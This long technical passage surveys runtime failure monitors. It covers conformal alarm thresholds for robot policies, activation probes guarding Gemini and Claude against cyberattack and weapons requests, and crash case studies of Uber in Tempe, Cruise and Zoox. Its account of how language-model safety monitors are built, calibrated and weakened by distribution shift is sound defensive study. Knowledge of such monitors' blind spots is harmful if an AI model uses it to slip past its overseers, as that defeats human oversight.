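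The monitor tracks which named features are on, how long they stay on, and how often they switch. Its alarm score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so it splits exactly into one contribution per feature. If the gripper closes short of the bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the feature "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, the monitor reports an early decision to close.

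Ahmed and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 99.1 for the named features on a policy called π0.5, against 98.8 for the full activations, with half as many false alarms. These figures aren't comparable with SAFE's, because the policies and tests differ. Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether the names matched the arm's movements by forcing single features to high values in OpenVLA. For twelve of fourteen kinds of movement, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps. Forcing a feature interferes with the policy, but they did it only in separate experiments, and monitoring leaves the policy unchanged.

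### An alarm threshold from 99 successful runs

To turn a failure score into an alarm, someone must choose a threshold. Several of these detectors use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past scores without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies a simple version to two-armed robots, reducing each run to its highest score.

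Suppose engineers set aside 99 successful runs that they did not use for training, and they want at most 5% of successful runs to raise a false alarm. For n calibration runs and a target rate α, the standard rule, which also appears in *SentryVLA* (2026), is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new run raises the alarm if its score ever goes above that value.

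This works because a new successful run from the same conditions as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, from 96 to 100, which has a 5% chance.

The extra 1 in the formula matters most when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the formula gives position 20, the largest score. Taking 95% of 20 instead gives position 19, and a new successful run would exceed that score with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With fewer than 19 runs, no calibration score is high enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

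Even with the correction, 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. The rate for their particular set will typically differ from 5% by about 2 percentage points.

SAFE varies the threshold over the run, setting it at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. This suits a score that normally rises as the robot works. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a robot may work faster or slower in new conditions, so the same moment in two runs may fall at different stages of the task.

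None of this limits how many failures the detector misses, because the engineers calibrate it only on successful runs. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 5% false-alarm target and still miss 95% of failures.

The guarantee also requires calibration runs that were not used to train the alarm. Ahmed and colleagues fitted their alarm and set its threshold on the same successful runs. Because the alarm has already adapted to those runs, their scores may be lower than those of new successful runs, so a new run's score can no longer be assumed equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking.

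### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The 5% figure assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs, including the new one, doesn't affect how likely their scores are. This assumption can easily fail once a robot is in service. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, changed surroundings and changes in operator behavior as possible causes.

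*SAFE* set its alarm thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. The false-alarm rate on successful runs stayed close to the target in two of five tests and exceeded it in the other three.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites a result that the false-alarm rate under new conditions can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is 0.1, a 5% false-alarm rate can rise to 15% at most. Engineers can use this limit only if they can estimate the distance, which requires successful runs from the new conditions.

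Detectors can also miss failures when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and new starting positions. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With π0, SAFE's average F1 over nine alarm settings was 0.41, while flagging every run would have scored 0.73. F1 favours flagging every run because it gives no credit for leaving successful runs unflagged, but a score as low as 0.41 probably means SAFE missed many failures.

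Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised F1 to 0.54 with π0, still well below the crude rule's score. With π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the crude rule's 0.77. Collecting more varied calibration runs therefore seems worthwhile, but engineers have to guess how conditions will change.

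### Probes on deployed language models

Developers of language models use the same kind of detector to find harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt, and don't use the answer. If a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system runs a protective measure instead of letting the model continue as normal. Google has deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

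Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by weighting each type of error, which conformal prediction doesn't do. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. The weights reflect how rare attacks are among the prompts Gemini receives.

In tests on short prompts, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions, and it missed 8.6% of attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same prompts, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security questions, and it missed the same share of attacks. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. These rates come from test collections, so they are not the rates Gemini's users experience.

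The team also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash decide 8% of cases gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Probes can also become less accurate when their inputs differ from their training data. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One design wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary long ones. It relies on the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, so a longer prompt probably creates more chances for a false alarm. The probe the team selected first averages scores over short stretches of the prompt, and its false-alarm rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

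*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that checks Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers as the model writes them, to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange. Most exchanges score below a first threshold and continue unaffected. The system sends the rest to a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, using both scores before the sigmoid step. The system stops an answer only if the combined score is high, and one high score is enough to block the rest of the answer.

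Anthropic first ran this system in shadow mode on real traffic for a month, from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many flags were wrong.

The system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier design, in which a single separate classifier read every exchange. A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, is estimated to need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. However, the system did not refuse less traffic than an earlier two-stage system without a probe, which refused 0.036% of traffic and needed eight times the computing power.

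Combining the probe with a separate classifier also improved detection. On the test data, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the guarded model's activations provide different evidence.

The decision to halt answers also affected how Anthropic trained the probe, because a single misleading token could trigger a flag and block the rest of a harmless answer. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and heavily penalised confident alarms on harmless exchanges. A probe that only wrote to a log could do without most of these measures.

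### When the score is wired to a stop

Any of these detectors becomes a protective classifier when it is connected to a stop, even though its formula and weights stay the same. SAFE was intended for this use, with an alarm leading either the robot to abandon the task or a person to take over. In its experiments, though, nobody intervened, and every run continued to its end.

Other designs intervene and then let the robot continue. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe that pauses the policy when its score crosses the threshold and predicts the type of failure. The system then moves the gripper a short distance, sideways for a bad grasp or towards the destination for a bad placement, and the policy resumes. *ProbeAct* (2026) reads the positions of objects from the policy's activations and checks whether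 an object moves with the gripper. If the object doesn't, a filter alters the policy's next action just enough to steer the arm away from the failure.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that a learned component explicitly report "unknown" or "degraded" when its working assumptions fail, and that a separate layer decide whether to intervene. This separation makes it easier to see which part changed the robot's behaviour, but the layer that decides can still be wrong.

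A detector meant to prevent a movement also needs synchronous monitoring, in which the policy waits for the detector's score before sending the command.

The false-alarm guarantee holds when the system only stops the robot, but not after it intervenes and restarts the policy. Until the first alarm, the robot behaves as it did in the calibration runs, so the 5% figure still applies to that alarm. After the system moves the gripper and restarts the policy, the robot may be in a situation that the calibration runs didn't include. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem for groups of controllers that use conformal thresholds as safety margins. Updating the margins changes how the controllers act, which changes their later scores, so the original guarantee may no longer hold.

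At a 5% false-alarm rate, an arm that completes 200 tasks a day would stop needlessly about ten times. Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of exchanges, a hundredth of that rate, and users can ask again if it blocks an answer.

Stopping the robot after an alarm also makes the detector's accuracy harder to measure. With a read-only detector, the robot carries on after an alarm, so engineers can count false alarms by checking which flagged runs succeeded. If the alarm stops the robot, they can't see whether the run would have succeeded. They could let a random sample of flagged runs continue, which is easy to justify for an arm stacking blocks on a table but much harder for one working next to people.

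## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: an emergency the operator was not told about

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but it did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

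The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed these seconds from the car's records. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A supporting document, *Vehicle Automation Report*, covers the software.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to assume where the object was going. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from this assumption and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

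Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the system treated it as stationary. The NTSB's timeline shows what this did to the predictions for Herzberg, who was walking from left to right towards the car's lane:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
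| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
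| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

After most label changes, the system predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, because it had discarded the positions that showed her walking. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane like traffic. She had just entered that lane 3.9 seconds before impact, but she was walking across it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system never predicted that she would be in the car's path. The car slowed slightly in the last 1.5 seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

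A steadier label might not have saved her. The label stayed at "bicycle" for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the predicted path was still wrong. If the system had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross. But it had no built-in assumption that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for people who do.

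### One second without braking

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require the car to brake with a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is how quickly the deceleration changes, so limiting it makes the brakes come on gradually.

In an emergency, the system began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. If not, the system sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

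The system gave the operator no alert when action suppression began. It did have an alert for an unavoidable collision, but sounded it only after the one-second hold. The NTSB's final report corrects its *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 on this point, which stated that "the system is not designed to alert the operator", a line quoted by Fortune (2018) and other outlets. The preliminary report also put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact instead of 1.2, and the braking threshold at 6.5 m/s² instead of 7.

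Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a serious concern. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so even one false emergency per thousand trips would have meant about 50 needless hard stops. On a 45 mph road, a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB doesn't say how many followed hard braking. Each car also had a trained operator who, if attentive, could probably judge better than the software whether a hazard was real. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

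These are good reasons to hold back the brakes, but much weaker reasons to hold back an alert. A false alert can't cause a rear-end crash unless the operator overreacts to it. Frequent false alerts would teach operators to ignore them, but one purpose of the one-second hold was to let the operator take over, and she had no way of knowing that it had begun. The NTSB records no separate reason for not alerting her.

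### What the system counted as a fault

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB's preliminary report said that the whole system was operating normally, with no fault messages. This was correct by the system's own definition of a fault. The system would have sounded an alert and handed control back to the operator if a sensor had failed or the car had been unable to record its data, but at least seven label changes in under five seconds did not trigger an alert.

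The sensors were working, and the lidar detected Herzberg throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The faults were in the classifier and in the rule that discarded her tracking history. As with the warehouse robot's person detector, a message giving only the latest label would have been useless, but the repeated changes of label were a sign that something was wrong.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which uses the Tempe crash as an example, suggests requiring a perception system to label an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. Checking that rule requires knowing the correct label, so it suits tests on recorded data that people have labelled. In a moving car, a monitor can only check whether successive labels agree. A simple monitor might report any object whose label changes three times within two seconds.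 The system's label for Herzberg changed at 5.2, 4.2 and 3.8 seconds before impact, so this rule would have produced a report 3.8 seconds before impact. That example benefits from hindsight, and the rule would miss an object that kept one wrong label throughout.

### If the operator had heard an alert sooner

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when action suppression began, would have given the operator one more second of warning without changing the car's braking. The estimates below of what she could have done in that second are rough calculations based on the NTSB's speeds and distances, not NTSB findings.

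The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so she needed about a second to act once she could see the road. The earlier alert might have made her look up 0.2 seconds sooner. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Judging by either response time, one more second would have made little difference.

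When action suppression began, the car was 20 to 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 21 metres to stop at the hardest braking that police found possible on that road, so the operator would have had to brake fully almost as soon as the alert sounded. The NTSB places the last chance to stop earlier, about two seconds before impact. It appears to have compared the time remaining with the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. This is cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time.

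Letting the car brake immediately would also have achieved little under its original limits. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining before impact. The car would have hit Herzberg at a speed in the low to mid 30s mph instead of 39 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to around 24 mph.

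A report of unstable labels 3.8 seconds before impact would have been much more useful. The operator could have stopped in time if she had started braking fully within about 2.6 seconds, or 1.8 seconds by the NTSB's stricter limit. If she had again taken three seconds, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at a little over 20 mph. These estimates assume she would have looked up, understood the danger and braked as hard as possible. The Uber car had an operator who could hear an alert, unlike the driverless Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

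Uber switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake controller couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research with a crash dummy, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down a great deal.

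### How often labels flicker in ordinary driving

Whether an alert for unstable labels would have been practical depends on how often labels change when nothing is wrong. Neither the final report nor the software document gives a rate for Uber's cars. The nearest measurement comes from roadside lidar sensors. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports that a system using these sensors labelled a reference car correctly in 99.6% of frames over 19 passes. The errors occurred as the car came into view, while the system was still estimating its size. The system also switched between several labels for another object as its size estimate grew, and labelled a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor as a pedestrian.

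This suggests that labels can be very stable for a clearly visible car, but less stable for newly detected objects and cyclists. It doesn't show how often a moving test car at night would raise an alert. If such a car passed 500 objects an hour and 1% of them triggered the rule, the operator would hear five alerts an hour, nearly all false because real emergencies are rare. Engineers could reduce the number of alerts by excluding parked cars and anything moving away from the road, but each exclusion could also suppress an alert about a real danger.

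The car could also slow down when its labels are unstable. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that automated vehicles should be able to assess their own inaccuracy, and that this car could probably have slowed down safely while it resolved the uncertainty, since there was no other traffic. A false alarm would then cause a few seconds of slower driving instead of a violent stop. Slowing down changes the driving decision, so it isn't a fault report, but it may be a better use of the signal than alerting somebody who isn't looking at the road.

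Recording the unstable labels instead of alerting the operator would have avoided false alerts. Uber's operators said they had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks on other trips. If the labels had also been unstable for some of those people, engineers could have seen the pattern in a log before anyone was hurt. But someone would have had to read the log, and Uber's handling of its other safety records gives little reason to assume anyone would have.

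### What the NTSB blamed and what Uber changed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding to Herzberg, according to the NTSB.

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation improves, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber relied on its operators as the main protection in an emergency but did not deal adequately with this problem. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the video,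 and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The NTSB also listed two other factors: Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, and prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) recounts.

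Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. The driving system now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on.

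Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed action suppression. This is weak evidence that the original concern was exaggerated, because Uber had changed much else at the same time and was testing on a one-mile loop at lower speeds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had made some of the changes in response to this crash, so we can infer little from the simulation about how the software would handle a different one.

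Most of these changes affected how the car drove. Neither the final report nor the software document mentions a new alert for unstable labels, although keeping the tracking history made such label changes less dangerous. Uber did add a camera system that detected when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

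## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a classifier that chose between stopping and pulling over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

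Cruise (2024) released two investigations in one document. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise hired both firms, supplied the data Exponent used, and blacked out much of the technical detail before publication. The Carnegie Mellon researcher Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two timelines and advised readers to assume that both investigations show Cruise in the best possible light.

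### How the kind of impact selected the response

The car had a collision detection subsystem that monitored for contact with the car's exterior. When its signals passed a threshold, it registered a collision and estimated how likely the collision was to have injured someone. Exponent lists two of the factors in that estimate: the kind of object hit, and whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. The resulting severity level determined the response. An emergency stop kept the car where it was, while an "outermost lane stop" allowed it to drive on, up to 100 feet or a full block, to find a place at the edge of the road.

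The subsystem distinguished only two kinds of object, treating anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a person. This was cautious, because an uncertain label for a small object couldn't weaken the response. Exponent concluded that the intermittent labelling of the pedestrian did not contribute to the car's movement after the impact, whereas changing labels had been a central problem in the Tempe crash.

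Exponent describes no similar safeguard for the location of the impact. The subsystem calculated the location from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. If a tracked position was wrong, the subsystem could place the impact on the wrong side of the car and choose the wrong response.

### Nine seconds on 5th Street

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

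| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's response |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | Continues at about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | None |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time | None |
| −0.25 | The software detects something in the space ahead | Starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
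| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | Stays still for about 0.05 seconds |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | Begins to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others' | Registers a malfunction and begins to stop |
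| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time | Remains stationary |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman argues that the car should also have treated the Nissan's collision as a warning. Exponent says the second collision may have been unavoidable even if it had. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, since braking when the Nissan hit her would have left about two seconds to spare.

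Just before impact, the car's lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane. Her tracked position was therefore wrong, and the subsystem placed the impact on the side of the car. Even with this mistake, the car didn't need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another.

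In its own summary, Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor but not a leading cause. That seems fair, although a correct map would probably have kept the car still. Koopman points out that map errors are inevitable, so a car's behaviour after a crash has to allow for them.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

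A check on the car's own condition stopped the dragging. Cruise's cars had five levels of "degraded state" for internal malfunctions. At the lowest level, a car finished its shift, and at the highest, it stopped quickly in its lane. A mismatch in the wheels' rotation put the car into one of these states. The mismatch was real, but it was caused by the person under the car, not a malfunction. The check helped because it did not depend on the tracked positions that had misled the collision subsystem. It responded about four seconds after the car moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

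### Two safe states and one classifier

The warehouse robot in the earlier example has one obvious safe state, with the relay open and the motors off, so "when in doubt, go to the safe state" is a usable rule. After a collision, a robotaxi has at least two possible safe states. It can stay still, which protects anyone under or beside the car, or pull over, which gets the car away from traffic and clears the road.

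A pullover is meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. Pulling over may reduce the risk from traffic while greatly increasing the risk to someone under the car.

The right choice depends on where the person is, which the subsystem got wrong. Suppose its designers had added a confidence score and programmed the car to go to a minimal risk condition whenever the score was low. If the car had done so by pulling over, it would still have dragged the pedestrian. A low score can show that the classifier may be wrong, but the designers still have to decide beforehand how the car should respond. An independent check on the classifier could help, but someone would also have to decide what happens when the two disagree.

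A fault report alone would have come too late, because the car moved off about 0.05 seconds after stopping, before anyone could have read a message. The message "side impact" would also have repeated the classifier's mistake, though a better one might have warned that the car had lost track of a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before hitting something. To give a person time to respond to either message, the car would have had to wait, which would have changed its decision.

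### Staying still by default

Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. The car can still pull over after waiting, but it can't undo harm it causes by moving. By his timeline, remote operators connected to this car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps".

Waiting for a remote operator's approval might not have stopped the car from pulling over. In notes that Quinn Emanuel examined, Cruise employees wrote that the remote assistance team had described the crash as a "minor collision", a type of crash after which the car was allowed to pull over. An operator who believed this might have approved the same movement.

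A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a person is under or against the car, H the harm from moving if someone is there, and B the cost of waiting if nobody is. Ignoring other costs, waiting is better when

q·H > (1 − q)·B, or equivalently q > B / (H + B).

If moving onto a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, waiting is better whenever q is above about 0.1%. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later reviewed Cruise records that listed 34 crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). If this crash was one of them, a person ended up under the car in at least one of the 34, or about 3%. One case can't establish a rate, and these records were selected for an investigation into pedestrians and behaviour after collisions. But the true rate would have to be about thirty times lower than 3%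 for pulling over to be the better choice at that ratio.

Blocking traffic can do harm, especially if the car is in the way of an ambulance. Koopman suggests that Cruise's design may have been influenced by criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis blocked streets. However, a rule that applies only after a collision would add far fewer stops than one that applies whenever the software is unsure. Many of the waits could also be short, since an operator who sees that the area is clear can let the car pull over.

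The risk of a rear-end crash is a stronger objection to sudden braking than to staying still. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall in March 2025 because its cars sometimes braked too hard. One trigger was a motorcyclist or cyclist approaching quickly from behind, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). Cruise's car had already stopped when it had to choose between staying and pulling over. Another vehicle could still have hit it from behind, but this danger is smaller on a street with a 25 mph limit than on a motorway.

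Stopping is also dangerous in some places. Zoox recalled the software in 105 robotaxis after one braked and stopped near a fire in heavy smoke, as Transport Topics reported in *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The update added smoke detection. A default of staying still therefore needs exceptions for places such as fire scenes and railway crossings, which the car needs a detector or a map to recognise. The detector or map could be wrong, but staying still seems the better default on ordinary city streets.

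### The recall of 950 systems

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2 November 2023) covered the collision detection subsystem in 950 driverless systems. The stated defect was that a car might pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the more frequent end of Cruise's range better, although a single event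 can't rule out the other end.

Cruise's remedy was a software update to the subsystem, which it said would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to service. But the recall report doesn't specify whether the new software located impacts more accurately or kept the car stopped more often when the location was uncertain. The second change would protect people in a wider range of crashes. NHTSA repeated Cruise's claim when it closed its investigation, without describing any test of its own.

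### A Zoox car and a fallen scooter rider

On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit a stationary, unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox paused its driverless service and installed new software by 21 May. The next day it filed a recall for 270 vehicles (Zoox, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025).

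Because of the defect, a car that was stopped or moving below 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right next to it and then drive off. Zoox said this risk didn't exist at higher speeds, partly because a separate system, running in parallel, detects impacts and notifies remote staff.

That system produces a report for a person to act on. Zoox doesn't say whether the system also keeps the car still until someone has looked, or whether it detected the scooter's impact on 8 May. The car started to move after that impact, so any notification didn't keep it still. As with Cruise's car, a report to remote staff is a reliable safeguard only if the car waits for their answer.

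### Who saw Cruise's data, and when

Cruise's car sent a three-second video to the remote assistance centre in Arizona within seconds of the crash. Two operators there knew something about the car's movement, according to notes from internal interviews that Cruise held more than a week later. At the scene, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled.

The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning. Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, at 3:45, an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved one or two car lengths, and posted this in a channel with 77 employees. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had received the information before that day's meetings with regulators.

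In those meetings, Cruise employees tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. NHTSA received a copy the same day, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles did not get one for another ten days. City officials watched the video properly that afternoon, saw the movement and asked about it. Cruise continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. *Forbes* published the first report of the dragging on 6 October.

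On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. Cruise's driverless cars therefore stayed on public roads for another three weeks. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise employees had intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A separate settlement with NHTSA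 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. NHTSA said two of those reports had left out what happened after the October impact.

The chief executive left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and no version of its driving system was on public roads.

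## Backup controllers, and who checks the switch

In the Cruise car, a classifier chose between two prepared responses to a collision. A runtime assurance system similarly switches between a learned controller and a trusted backup. Engineers verify the backup and the rule for switching to it, rather than trying to prove that the learned controller is safe, so the safety of the whole machine depends on the switching rule.

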